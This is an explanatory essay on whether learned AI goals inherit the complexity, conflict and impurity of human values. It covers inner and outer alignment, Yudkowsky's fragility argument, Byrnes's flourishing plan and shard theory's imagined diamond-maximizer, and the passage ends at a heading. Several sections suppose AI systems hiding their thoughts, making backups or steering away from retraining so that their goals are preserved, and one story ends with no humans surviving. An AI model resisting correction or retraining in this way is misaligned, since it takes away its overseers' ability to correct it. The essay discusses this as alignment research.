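# Whether learned proxies for human values inherit the complexity and conflicts of those values

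## What a learned goal could take over from human values

Developers of AI systems cannot write down what people care about in a form a machine could follow, so they have the machine learn it from people's choices between two answers, their approval and complaints, and the enormous amount of text they have written. The result is a *proxy*, a stand-in for human values. Since the 2000s, researchers in AI alignment (the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want) have argued over how much of human values a proxy must contain before anyone could safely let a powerful system act on it. Human values are hard to copy because people value many things at once, those things conflict, and some of people's motives are ones they would not defend.

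### A care home

Suppose a care home installs a system that unlocks doors, plans meals and outings, and decides when to call a nurse. Its makers want it to give the residents a good life. They have no definition of a good life, so they ask relatives and nurses which of two ways of handling a situation is better, and train the system on several thousand answers. In one situation that often comes up, a resident who is unsteady on her feet wants to walk alone in the garden after supper. Her son would keep the door locked. The nurse on duty, who found her lying on the path last spring, would still let her go.

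*Complexity* means that human values have many separate dimensions that no short rule captures. A good life in this home involves safety, freedom, company, privacy, decent food, relief from pain, being told the truth, and having something to do. *Conflict* means that two values, or two people's values, favor different options in the same case. The garden door involves both kinds, since the son disagrees with the nurse and the nurse is torn between values of her own. *Impurity* covers the elements of people's values or judgments that they would disown on reflection, such as prejudice or spite. Perhaps the nurses' answers slightly but consistently favor residents who are quiet and say thank you, and a few relatives give lower ratings to any outing that would reduce an inheritance. Most of them would be ashamed to see the pattern. Some cases are less clear. A night nurse who prefers calm evenings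 may be looking after herself, or may know that exhausted staff make mistakes.

A proxy could pick up complexity, conflict or impurity without the others. A system that learned in fine detail what each resident likes to eat and wear would have a complex goal with hardly any conflict in it, because giving one resident what they like doesn't stop another from getting what they like. A system that tracked only falls per month and hours spent outdoors would have a simple goal but would still face the garden conflict every evening. A system that had learned only that quiet residents are good residents would have taken over just an impurity.

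### From values to a learned drive

The son's and the nurse's values influence the system indirectly, in three steps. The values lead to judgments, the makers turn those judgments into a training signal, and training on that signal gives the system a *learned drive*, a tendency to steer toward some kind of outcome. Each step can lose or add something.

A judgment contains less information than the values behind it. A son who compares two short descriptions gives one bit of information about what he wants for his mother, who gives no judgment of her own even though it is her life. Much of the research literature overlooks this loss of information. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, finds that most of them do not define values and rely on "preferences" instead, which risks reducing complex and culturally situated ideas to binary choices.

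Developers then usually use the judgments to train a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a single score. That score has to represent both the son's answer and the nurse's. Developers then use the scores to train another model.

Training adjusts a system until its behavior scores well, and many different goals could produce the same good scores. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a maze. An agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red, so reaching doors and reaching red things earn identical rewards. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the doors, or it may go just as competently to the red objects.

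Residents of the care home who stay in their chairs do not fall, so a system that had learned the goal of keeping residents seated could please the relatives throughout training. Hubinger and colleagues call this side-effect alignment in their paper's glossary, where pursuing the wrong goal directly raises the training score as long as conditions stay the same. If a physiotherapist later told a resident to walk more, keeping that resident seated would no longer please anyone.

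The same paper introduced the terms *outer alignment* and *inner alignment*. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the training objective and what the programmers intend. Inner alignment means closing the gap between the training objective and the objective that the trained system pursues. In the care home, outer alignment covers the steps from values to judgments to the signal, and inner alignment covers the step from the signal to the drive. Hubinger and colleagues define inner alignment only for a system that searches among possible plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. (In their example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching.) People now commonly use the term more loosely, for any trained system with some sort of drive.

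Neither inner nor outer alignment by itself removes impurities such as prejudice. If the nurses' judgments favor quiet residents and the training signal reproduces those judgments, a perfectly inner-aligned system will learn the same prejudice. The signal is accurate if the makers wanted the system to learn what the nurses chose, but wrong if they wanted it to learn what the nurses would endorse after thinking it over.

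### Complex and fragile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known case that a rough copy of human values would not be good enough. His case consists of two claims that people often treat as one.

In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI that had to do right without looking any further at humans would need preferences containing a large amount of information. He measures this by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates a thing. To illustrate the claim, he uses the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake. It includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, justice, adventure and a good name. These values are hard to reduce to one another. Freedom makes people happier, for example, so a weak happiness-seeking system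 might give them some, but a powerful one would look for something more efficient, such as sedating the residents of a care home or, in Yudkowsky's example, creating a large number of brains set to maximum happiness.

Yudkowsky thinks factual reasoning has a compact core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses and update on the evidence. Natural selection gave humans the abilities to find fruit trees and avoid snakes, and the same abilities later let them understand planetary orbits. He thinks morality has no such core, so a system that does well on a varied set of moral problems may still fail on the next unfamiliar one. He admits that nobody can establish this for certain without a worked-out metaethics, an account of what moral claims are about.

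He also argues by counting that most strings of 1,000 bytes do not compress, so we should expect in advance that clever reductions of human value to a single principle will fail. He puts the share of strings that shrink to 990 bytes at under one in 1,024, but it is far smaller, at most about one in 2^80. However, this argument applies to strings drawn at random, whereas human values came from evolution and culture, whose regularities tend to carry over into what they produce. The record of failed reductions, from Bentham's attempt to reduce everything to pleasure onward, seems to be better evidence.

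The other claim, fragility, is that a slightly wrong copy of human values could lose all of the value. Yudkowsky argues that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might produce none of the value rather than 95% of it, because the missing bytes could be the ones that require somebody to be conscious. *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes three minds that each lack one part of human values. A mind without a dislike of repetition replays one optimized experience forever. A mind that wants the feelings of discovery and love, but not real discoveries or real lovers, gives itself only the feelings. A mind that values everything except subjective experience makes discoveries that nobody enjoys, though Yudkowsky concedes he does not know whether such a mind is possible. He concludes that a worthwhile future needs "detailed reliable inheritance from human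 morals and metamorals", where metamorals are roughly the standards people use to revise their morals.

He says that more than one of the possible omissions is fatal, not that all of them are. Complexity alone does not make value fragile. A shopper who forgets one item on a long list still comes home with dinner. A care-home system that ignored music would leave the residents somewhat worse off, while one that ignored whether they were awake could leave them with nothing of value.

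The examples also assume that the mind pursues its flawed goal to the limit and that nobody can stop it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) has since given formal tests of fragility in that limit. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts fragility for goals about long-term outcomes that a system pursues extremely hard, but denies that AI systems need such goals. In his view, a system whose motives mainly rule out certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, could differ much more from human values and still follow instructions safely.

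### What evolution did not copy

Human values are themselves an example of learned proxies. Natural selection favors genes by one criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism leaves through its own offspring and its relatives'. Yet the humans it produced care about sugar, sex, status, their children, music and finding things out, and they invented contraception so they could have sex without reproducing.

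In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky explains why humans did not evolve to pursue fitness itself. Brains that learned from reward existed for millions of years before brains that could plan far ahead. An animal with the older kind of brain cannot foresee that eating fat in autumn will help it survive the winter, so selection favored brains that found fat immediately rewarding. Such rewards correlated with reproduction over the long run and with behavior over the next few minutes. When brains that could plan evolved, they planned how to get these existing rewards. This required a far smaller change than rebuilding the brain around the concept of fitness, which no human held until very recently and nobody could have acted on well without knowing a good deal of biology. Selection for the single criterion of fitness therefore produced what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire".

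Evolution selected humans for a single criterion, fitness, but humans developed many values. Their complexity came from the process of selection, not from the criterion itself. Conflicts between values arose the same way. A taste for sugar and a wish to stay healthy both once served fitness, but they conflict when someone is deciding whether to eat dessert. A trained AI system might likewise develop many conflicting drives, and that alone would not show that any of them were human values.

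Hubinger and colleagues, who use the analogy with evolution themselves, say in a footnote that they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. They offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof. Carlsmith argues that natural selection had no way to direct human motives at genetic fitness because no human had the concept, whereas today's AI systems learn from a vast amount of human writing and so have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in their development.

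### Knowing values and having them

An agent can know a person's values, and so predict well what that person would favor, without having those values guide its own actions. A burglar, for example, may know exactly which things in a house its owner would most hate to lose. Similarly, the care-home system could predict the son's answers almost perfectly and still aim for occupied chairs.

The distinction was easy to overlook while no machine knew much about human values. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building and who has a device that brings about any outcome its user specifies. When the user asks for the mother to be as far as possible from the building's center, the gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. Each patch to the wish leaves another terrible way to grant it, and Yudkowsky concludes that no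 wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality. Language models now understand what people want rather well, though some readers had taken the story to mean that machines would fail to.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that this success should have changed some minds at MIRI. He distinguishes getting an AI to understand human values from specifying them in a function that people can consult, and both from getting an AI to care about them. He grants that MIRI never thought understanding was the obstacle. But its researchers did expect specification to be hard; Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, wrote in 2016 that human preferences are "complex, multi-faceted, and often contradictory". According to Barnett, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had come a long way toward supplying the specification. It judges whether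 an outcome is good or bad about as sensibly as an ordinary person does, and everyone can see its answers. He thinks a successor could serve as an adequate human value function. The complexity of human values would then show little more than that an AI has to learn them, because programmers cannot write them out by hand. Barnett's premise is harder to deny now that models have improved a great deal since 2023.

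Yudkowsky replied in a note he added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in 2024. He says the essay was about how complicated human values are, and therefore how much one has to get into an AI's wants, and that it made no claim about what a superintelligence could understand or predict. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, made a similar point with an example from evolution. People who learn what natural selection "intended" sex for understand the process that made them, but they do not suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent.

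Much of this dispute disappears once it is clear which step each argument addresses. Barnett's argument is about outer alignment, where it is strong. The makers of the care-home system could ask a language model many of their questions and get more patient answers than the son's. Barnett agrees that the problem of inner alignment is unchanged, and he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

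Carlsmith adds that early knowledge of human concepts makes it more likely, though not certain, that those concepts will structure an AI's motives. That seems right, but the same knowledge also includes concepts that would be wrong targets. A system that understands the care home has a concept of what is good for the resident and an equally usable concept of what her son will tick on the form, and training rewards the tick. Experiments are needed to find out which of the two a trained system picks up.

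In a special case, a model's understanding of human values itself becomes the objective. This can happen in two ways. First, a language model can score another system's behavior. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* describes this practice as replacing human annotators and raises the concern that it may close off other ways to contest the values in these systems. Second, a system's goal may refer to its own understanding. Hubinger and colleagues call a system corrigibly aligned when its objective "points to" its model of the training objective, so the goal becomes more accurate as the model does.

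Either way, the goal takes on everything in the system's understanding, including its flaws. Barnett's standard for an adequate value function is "about as good as humans", so an adequate one could still have human prejudices. The pointer that Hubinger and colleagues describe also leads to the training objective rather than the values behind it. A system that pointed accurately to the care home's signal would get steadily better at favoring quiet residents.

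### Partial preferences, incomplete preferences and partial concern

Writers on this subject use "partial" in several unrelated senses. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong uses *partial preference* to mean a preference, inside a person's mental model, between situations that differ in a few respects. The nurse pictures this resident this evening, with the path dry, and prefers the door open to shut. She has not considered January, the other residents, or the home's insurers.

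*Incomplete preferences* leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equal. The son, for example, may have no answer when asked to choose between three more years for his mother behind a locked door and two years with the garden. If he thought the options equal, a slightly nicer room in one of them would be enough to make him choose it, but it isn't.

*Partial concern* is a small weight on human welfare among a system's many other goals. The care-home system, for example, might treat the residents' good life as a minor item alongside low heating bills, full occupancy and a hundred other goals. *On the fragility of values* argues that a system that maximized human values plus some other quantity would still run a good world, provided that the addition made the outcome only a little worse by the measure of human values. On that argument, values are fragile while someone is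 still defining them, but fairly robust to added goals once the definition is complete. However, a minor item among a hundred could lose far more than a little, and even a small weight has to cover all human values. A system that gave full weight to most of them but left out the dislike of repetition would produce the mind that replays its one experience forever.

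## A goal built on the concept of human flourishing

If an AI system already understands what people mean by a good life, its makers might be able to turn that understanding into its goal. In 2023, Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, worked out a plan to find the concept "human flourishing" inside the system and edit the system so that this concept appeals to it enormously. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he still calls this his "plan for mediocre alignment".

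Byrnes's plan is meant for what he calls brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), which nobody has built yet. It would learn roughly as a human brain learns over a lifetime. It would be a *model-based reinforcement learner*, meaning it would learn a model of the world, use the model to imagine plans, and rate those plans with a value function learned from past rewards. Byrnes thinks his plan is probably irrelevant to very different kinds of AI, though it could come to apply to language models the more developers turn them into reinforcement learners.

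### Learning to love the moon

Byrnes introduces the idea with a human example. Suppose the person you admire most tells you that the moon is wonderful, and you are so impressed that you become enthusiastic about it. You might collect moon trading cards, put up a poster and dream of going there. If a supervillain threatened to blow up the moon, you would be horrified.

In Byrnes's account, one part of the brain (roughly the cortex) produces thoughts, and another (roughly the basal ganglia) gives each thought a *valence*, or how attractive or unattractive it feels. To decide what to do, a person thinks a thought, notices its valence, and goes on to the next one. Reasons for acting end at something the person finds good or bad in itself. If someone says you ought to put pebbles in your ears, for example, you will keep asking why until the answer reaches something of that kind. The enthusiast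 has come to find the moon good in itself.

It is strange for the moon to have a valence. An action can be good because someone can do it, and a state of the world can be good because someone can try to bring it about, but the moon is neither. Byrnes agrees that a smart enthusiast would notice this, but he thinks the enthusiasm would still shift their behavior, because their reflections on this are also thoughts with valences.

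In Byrnes's simple model, the valence of a thought is a weighted average of the valences of its parts. The thought of a moon poster, for example, contains "the moon", "a poster hanging on the wall" and "a white circle on a black background". The weights depend on what the person is attending to and which comparisons come to mind. Taken literally, the model would make blowing up the moon attractive too, since that thought also contains the moon. Byrnes answers that this thought has two steps, in which the moon is present and then absent, and that the loss gets the opposite sign.

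### Installing the concept

To build the AI version, developers would first train the system as if they cared only about its abilities. It would learn the concept of human flourishing during this training because it would need to understand people who used the phrase. The developers would then look for the internal activity that corresponds to the concept. They might play the system videos and record which artificial neurons respond when somebody says "human flourishing". They would set the valence of that activity very high and, perhaps, the valence of everything else to zero. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes adds that they would probably let the system's desires go on changing, but limit the changes so that this desire could never fade and no other could rival it.

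For the edit to work, the system has to grasp the concept before it is willing and able to hide its thoughts, make backup copies or otherwise resist. Byrnes hopes there would be a gap between those two points. Developers could try to widen it by isolating the system or by letting it learn only by observation at first.

Byrnes leaves open which concept to use, but he has reasons for using human flourishing as his example. One alternative is *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. Byrnes has no idea what a world that satisfied it would look like, so he doubts that an AI could recognize one. Another is "I am being helpful and accepting correction". To find that concept, developers would have to catch the system being sincerely helpful, and a system that was only pretending would look the same from outside. By contrast, a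 system can learn the concept of human flourishing by watching people.

Under this plan, the developers don't have to write out human values by hand, because the complexity comes with the concept of human flourishing. That concept already contains whatever the system has learned about how people use the phrase. But the developers don't know exactly what they have installed. Byrnes describes the concept as a bundle of associations that is not terribly coherent and whose details are hard to predict.

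### What happens to conflicts

The example of the care home's garden door shows what might happen to a conflict between values. The numbers are invented and are not Byrnes's. Suppose the system's concept of flourishing responds to health, freedom and closeness to other people, and that a plan's appeal is a weighted average of the three responses. Plan 1 keeps the door locked and seats the resident with her friends after supper. It scores 0.9 for health, 0.2 for freedom and 0.7 for closeness. Plan 2 lets her walk in the garden and scores 0.6 for health, 0.7 for freedom and 0.5 for closeness.

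| Weights on health, freedom, closeness | Plan 1 (door locked) | Plan 2 (door open) |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.675 | 0.600 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.625 |

The plans tie when health, freedom and closeness have equal weights. The door stays locked if health gets half the weight and opens if freedom does. The plan with the locked door always scores higher when freedom has less than about 0.29 of the weight, and always lower when freedom has more than 0.375. Between those thresholds, the result depends on how the remaining weight is split between health and closeness.

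In Byrnes's model, these weights depend on what the system happens to be attending to, not on anyone's choice. The system might lock the door if a report began with the resident's fall last spring, but open it if the report began with the resident's love of roses. Safety and freedom still conflict, but the decision between them now depends on arbitrary details.

In the same conflict, the nurse wants the resident to be both safe and free, and each desire motivates her separately. If she opens the door, she still worries, so she may look out of the window every few minutes or ask a colleague to walk along. The system has only one drive, which has inherited the associations in a human concept but not a person's competing motives. Health and freedom matter to it only as signs that a scene matches the concept, so once a plan scores well enough overall, the system has no remaining motive to protect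 the value that the plan sacrifices.

Averaging also lets high scores on some values make up for a low score on another. A plan that gave the resident perfect health and constant company but no freedom would score 0.667 with equal weights and beat both other plans. Byrnes has discussed a related design in which several learned scores rate each plan, and he says adding them up is probably a bad answer for this reason. He would use strongly diminishing returns or minimum thresholds instead. A minimum for freedom would help the resident, but someone would then have to separate freedom from the rest of the concept and decide how much is enough. Building the goal on the concept of flourishing was supposed to avoid that work.

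As for impurity, the system would probably not become spiteful, since hardly anyone would call spite a form of flourishing. It could more easily become prejudiced. If the videos of people flourishing mostly show people who are young, fit and well off, an old woman in a quiet garden could match the concept poorly.

### Could the system fool itself?

Byrnes doesn't expect a system that wants human flourishing to convince itself that everyone is already flourishing, or that "human flourishing" is another name for hydrogen, even though changing its beliefs might be easier than changing the world. To tamper with its beliefs, the system would first need a plan to do so, and it would judge that plan by its current values. Similarly, someone who loves the moon would not respond to a supervillain's threat against it by taping a white paper circle to the ceiling and training themselves to believe the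 circle was the moon.

A commenter on the plan replied that humans do this all the time. People who say they value peace and harmony often just avoid arguments, which makes the underlying quarrel harder to settle. The commenter claimed more generally that people can value only what they can perceive. Someone who can't tell a real smile from a pained one may try to care about happiness, but in practice will care about upturned lips. Such a mistake is also hard to correct, because people judge a correction by the values they already have. Someone told that the paper circle is not the moon would see the correction as a bad deal, because the real moon is much harder to protect than a piece of paper.

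Byrnes objected that people can care about things they will never see, such as creatures too far away for light from them ever to reach us. The commenter agreed, but had meant that caring about a thing requires some way of representing it. That seems right. Byrnes's argument explains why a system would not knowingly replace its goal with a fake. It doesn't help if the system's concept was wrong to begin with, and the system would defend that wrong concept for the same reason.

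They also disagreed about how people get over such mistakes. A child who eats too many sweets feels sick and afterwards wants them less. The commenter saw this as the child's desires growing wiser, while Byrnes saw it as the brainstem sending a negative reward and a learning algorithm lowering the valence of sweets. Either way, humans have a process that keeps revising what they want, and Byrnes points out that he deliberately left it out of his plan, apart from the single edit. He cares most about what the system wants when it makes its plans, because an AI's regret after wiping out humanity would be no consolation. But without any later revision, an error in the concept would remain.

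### The words, the future and the battery

The activity that developers find by playing videos might represent a person saying the words "human flourishing", or a person saying them in a video, rather than flourishing itself. Byrnes accepts that this could go wrong, and he would have researchers study when the neurons respond and what they connect to before anyone made the edit. The system would also have to learn that the real world is real and videos are not. That might require training it in a robot body, which would be a disadvantage in a competitive market.

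He has since written more skeptically about how much such inspection can achieve. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), he warns that some of what a brain-like system learns may be impossible to describe, like the many small habits of a charismatic salesperson. The system would hold millions of concepts and keep changing as it ran, and a company that kept pausing it for study could lose to a rival that didn't. These points do not rule out the plan, because checking one concept once takes less work than understanding a whole system, but they make it harder to know whether the concept still means the same thing a year later.

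Even an AI with the right concept might prevent change. People who had merged with computers might be a poor match for *human* flourishing, so the AI might stop anyone from merging. Byrnes says this seems possible and that there are probably many similar problems. Elsewhere he imagines an AI that prevents human society from ever changing again, because any change would make the match worse, and another that replaces people with an endless version of *The Sims*, a computer game about simulated households. The game would be a bad match for flourishing, but perhaps less bad than anything the AI could do with real people.

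A more mundane worry is that a system with no feelings about anything except flourishing might forget to charge its battery. It could in principle reason that charging would help it to help people, but Byrnes thinks any real system would need shortcuts. He would therefore let useful steps acquire some positive valence, much as repeated reward forms drives in animals. He concedes that the system might then reflect on its life and decide that it preferred those steps. But a step that gets its valence from flourishing should end up with less valence than flourishing itself, and his proposal requires only that the system's good feelings about flourishing are not eliminated entirely.

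### When the concept comes apart

The things we associate with human flourishing usually occur together. People who are healthy, free, loved and busy with things they care about also tend to say their lives are going well. In unfamiliar situations, some of these things can occur without the others. A drug might make people blissful and incurious, or a new technology might let someone split into two people who share a childhood. If a system learned the concept from ordinary life, such a case would match some of its associations very well and others badly.

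Humans also meet cases their concepts don't fit. According to Byrnes, they think about such a case from several angles and keep checking their feelings about it, which come from social instincts they still have. The AI in his plan has no such instincts. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he says it might, for example, form a preference more or less at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or replace the confused concept with new ones, which would start out with neutral valence and leave it indifferent to people.

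Byrnes thinks people easily underestimate this problem because "flourishing" is partly a word for "good". When a person asks whether some strange future counts as human flourishing, they use their whole moral sense and say yes if the future seems good to them, so the concept seems to extend perfectly to new cases. For the AI, the same word stands for a learned pattern, without that moral sense behind it.

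Language models seem to be a counterexample, since they give sensible answers about very odd scenarios. Byrnes replies that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so those scenarios are not really new to the models. A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* made a better case against him, saying that much of morality comes from culture and argument rather than instinct. Most people for most of history lived alongside slavery without objecting to it, and hardly anyone before the eighteenth century had the very general compassion that utilitarians defend. An AI could learn this kind of moral reasoning from human writing, and models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus already appear to use it.

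The history counts against the idea that instinct alone tells people how to extend their values. An AI whose concept of flourishing included how people argue about it would have more to guide it than a list of typical scenes. But the people persuaded by those arguments already had some sympathy to appeal to. We don't know whether learned reasoning could guide a system that had no moral feelings.

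Developers could try to make the system notice when its concept no longer fits. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic about detecting such moments but much less optimistic about what should happen next. A system that rejected every doubtful plan might never do anything, and its owners would then reduce its caution until it became useful. The system could instead stop and wait for programmers to inspect its thoughts, but he expects it would stop too often for them to keep up. Or it could *want* to ask for guidance, but that desire would also rest on a concept with its own strange cases, such as a supervisor who was drunk or dead.

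Other researchers hope to find concepts precise enough to keep their meaning however the system's understanding changes. Byrnes does not think this approach is obviously doomed, but he knows of no concept that is precise in every future the AI could bring about, safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and useful for protecting the world against other dangerous AIs.

### Much better than today

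Byrnes does not know whether the plan would lead to a good future, which he defines as one "much better than the world today". That rules out a future in which an AI turns everything into paperclips. He says he has no plan with any hope of reaching the best possible future, because that would be a much narrower target.

This standard explains how Byrnes could list so many problems in 2023 and still be more hopeful than some of his colleagues. He understood Nate Soares of MIRI to be at least 90% confident that developers would not get anywhere close to the goal they intended. Byrnes himself thought a concept learned from people had a decent chance of leading to a future with many conscious beings in it, for better or worse. He was cautiously optimistic that the AI would not engage in mass torture, but thought it might wipe out humanity.

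Byrnes has become more pessimistic since then, mainly because learning more about the world can undermine the concepts an AI's goals are built on. He leans toward expecting an obvious disaster, because he thinks most common-sense ideas about what is good rest on confusions that a better understanding of the world would clear up. He admits that he has no crisp argument for this. Some other researchers expect an AI with a slightly wrong concept to go off course gradually, or to produce a good future that could have been better.

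### Copying social instincts instead

Most of Byrnes's recent work concerns a different source of motivation, the innate drives that make people care about one another. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* he argues that all human desires, including those for friendship and justice, come directly or indirectly from innate rewards. If MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, received a reward of zero for everything, it would act at random forever and never begin to pursue justice. A brain-like AGI would also have a reward function, and its programmers would have to decide what it should reward.

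*Social drives 1* (2025) names four social rewards, which Byrnes summarizes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think a friend is happy and unpleasant to think a friend is suffering. Approval Reward is the special case in which the friend is thinking about you, and it develops into pride and a wish to live up to one's own standards. Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward are the versions for enemies, and make people enjoy an enemy's pain and pick fights.

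Programmers could deliberately remove an impurity by copying the first two and leaving out the others. But people seem to understand an emotion in others partly by briefly simulating it, so Byrnes suspects that an AI might need a little spite, perhaps only during training, for its sympathy to work properly.

An AI with both of the remaining drives, sympathy and approval, would have competing motives and not just a concept with several associations. Byrnes thinks that sympathy alone would lead a powerful AI to maximize bliss, for example by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval should push against this, because it leads to respect for other people's preferences and pride in being honest and helpful. The balance again depends on how the drives are weighted. Sympathy has to be strong enough to matter but not so strong that it overrides everything else, and nobody knows the right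 weight.

Attaching the drives to the right things is also difficult. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) addresses how drives specified by genes can respond to ideas that each brain has to learn. Byrnes proposes that the process starts with simple innate detectors for things such as faces and voices, which train the brain to respond to the thought of a person even when nobody is there. An AI with similar detectors might care about too few beings and treat humans as most humans treat bacteria, or care about too many and spend its resources on teddy bears. In a comment on *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes says he is strongly concerned that Approval Reward won't work in an AGI, though he has no proof that it can't. Among other things, he worries that people may be honest partly because they fear getting caught, a fear that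 a far more powerful AI wouldn't have.

Whichever drives the programmers choose, they must also decide whether to let those drives keep changing. If the AI keeps learning from rewards, it will eventually find situations where the rewards no longer match what its makers intended. If the learning stops, the AI's understanding will still change, and its old values will no longer mean what they did. Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable. He now leans toward letting the values change, as they do in human societies, and trusting the AI to preserve the ones it considers important, which is nearly the opposite of what his flourishing plan did.

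Byrnes's current favorite plan is to build an AI that delights in understanding things and takes pride in telling people the truth even when they don't want to hear it. It would study the dangers of advanced AI and discuss the options with humans, who would make the decisions, rather than build the future by itself. Its values would still matter because it would have to know which features of a plan people care about. Byrnes writes that he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that every alternative he can think of seems worse.

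## Many learned drives, and whether reflection merges them

Byrnes's flourishing plan would give an AI one drive. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner expect ordinary learning from reward to produce many drives, each active only in some situations. They published this view, which they call shard theory, in 2022, when Pope was a PhD student at Oregon State University and Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. They think human values are such a collection of drives, and that conflict among them is normal. On their account, an AI that learned from reward would also have conflicting drives, at least until it could think about them and perhaps rearrange them.

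### How reward builds a drive

CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) illustrates the theory with a friend's smile, which activates a person's reward center. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to see the friend or tell a joke, so similar thoughts become more likely in similar situations. After many smiles, the person has a lasting drive toward friendship that influences decisions when friends are around. Pope and Turner call such a drive a shard.

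A single shard can consist of many small rules. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022), Turner describes a liking for candy as a few thousand of them. One makes the person grab candy when they see it, and another makes them salivate when they are hungry and hear the word "candy". Without the salivation rule, the person would still like candy in the ordinary way.

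When several drives are active at once, each raises the odds of the kind of plan that used to earn reward. Pope and Turner compare this to bidding. A reader pointed out a close parallel in a popular account of the lamprey's brain, in which separate regions for mating, fleeing and tracking prey send signals of different strengths to the striatum, which lets the strongest signal control the muscles. Another reader complained that nearly everything true in shard theory had already appeared in research on predictive processing and on minds made of many agents, which, if true, would make the theory less original but not less likely to be right.

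Pope and Turner's claim about genes is more doubtful. They argue that the genome can't directly specify something like a fear of death, because it can't locate the concept of death in a brain that hasn't learned it yet. A commenter objected that political attitudes are partly heritable. Turner replied that mathematical skill seems heritable too, and that genes could affect it by changing how parts of the brain learn, without encoding any mathematics. That answers the objection, but it also means two systems could receive the same rewards and form different values, which matters for an AI whose learning differs from a brain's.

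The nurse at the care home fits the theory well. One drive becomes active when the resident reaches for her coat, and another when the nurse remembers last spring's fall. Both drives are real values of hers, and neither is just an obstacle to the other.

In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about alignment research, Pope argued that developers should copy the process that forms human values as closely as they can. He compared this to reproducing a classical painting. A photograph would be more accurate in everything the camera records, but a painted copy would also reproduce some of the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint, which might turn out to matter. Likewise, a process like the human one might give an AI some version of a value that nobody thought to specify, such as the dislike of boredom.

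The same process also gave people spite and prejudice, and Pope's argument gives no reason to expect a copy to leave them out. He does say that people sort their own motives. Most people want to go on being good, but a programmer who is better at Python than JavaScript doesn't need to stay that way. Pope thinks this sorting comes partly from other people's reactions and partly from applying some of one's preferences to others. An AI would therefore also need to learn to sort its motives roughly as people do.

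### A drive for diamonds

Turner worked through the theory with an imaginary AI that makes diamonds. He chose diamonds to set aside the complexity of human values while keeping the problem of getting a chosen drive into a machine. The story counts as a success even if the AI kills everyone, provided it cares about diamonds and makes a lot of them. Turner made up many of the details and does not claim that events would go this way.

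The developers start with a large model that has already learned the concept of a diamond from images and text. They teach it to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk toward diamonds because they want them. The developers then reward the model for approaching diamonds. They sometimes replace the diamond with another object and penalize the model for approaching it, so that it doesn't learn to approach gems or shiny things in general. Turner puts this step very early, when the AI doesn't yet know that anyone is training it and so can't fake its behavior. He expects the training to attach the behavior to the diamond concept, because the model already has that concept and it separates the rewarded trials from the penalized ones.

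The tasks then get harder, from walking to a diamond, to winning simulated chess games, to solving real mazes. Each task ends near a diamond. Diamonds are present at every reward, so the drive toward them grows more than the drives toward chess or mazes. The developers also offer gambles, and reward the AI for choosing a 50% chance of five diamonds over a certain two. The gamble is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, so rewarding that choice teaches the AI to care about how many diamonds it can expect to get.

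The AI also acquires a drive for power, which helps with most tasks, and weaker drives for reward, games and human approval. Eventually it starts to think about its own thinking. Turner compares this to a person who wants pretzels only when a bag of them is nearby, and who has to know this about themselves to predict whether they will leave the house without eating. Once the AI can predict how training will change it, it steers away from changes that would make it care less about diamonds, because those changes would lead to fewer diamonds.

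Its drives still interfere with one another. One of them might make the AI look at a nearby diamond and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 others far away. Acquiring the 100 first and looking at the nearby one afterwards would have been better for both drives. Even in this story, which was written to illustrate shard theory, Turner expects the AI to notice such losses on reflection and merge its drives, rewriting itself around a single utility function that is a compromise among them.

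Turner does not think the merger would leave only one value. He considers an AI that purely maximizes diamonds extremely hard to build and unnatural. An AI that cared about both diamonds and staples could use the comets best suited to each. But the weak drive for human approval does not affect how his story ends, and no humans survive in it.

### Soares's objections

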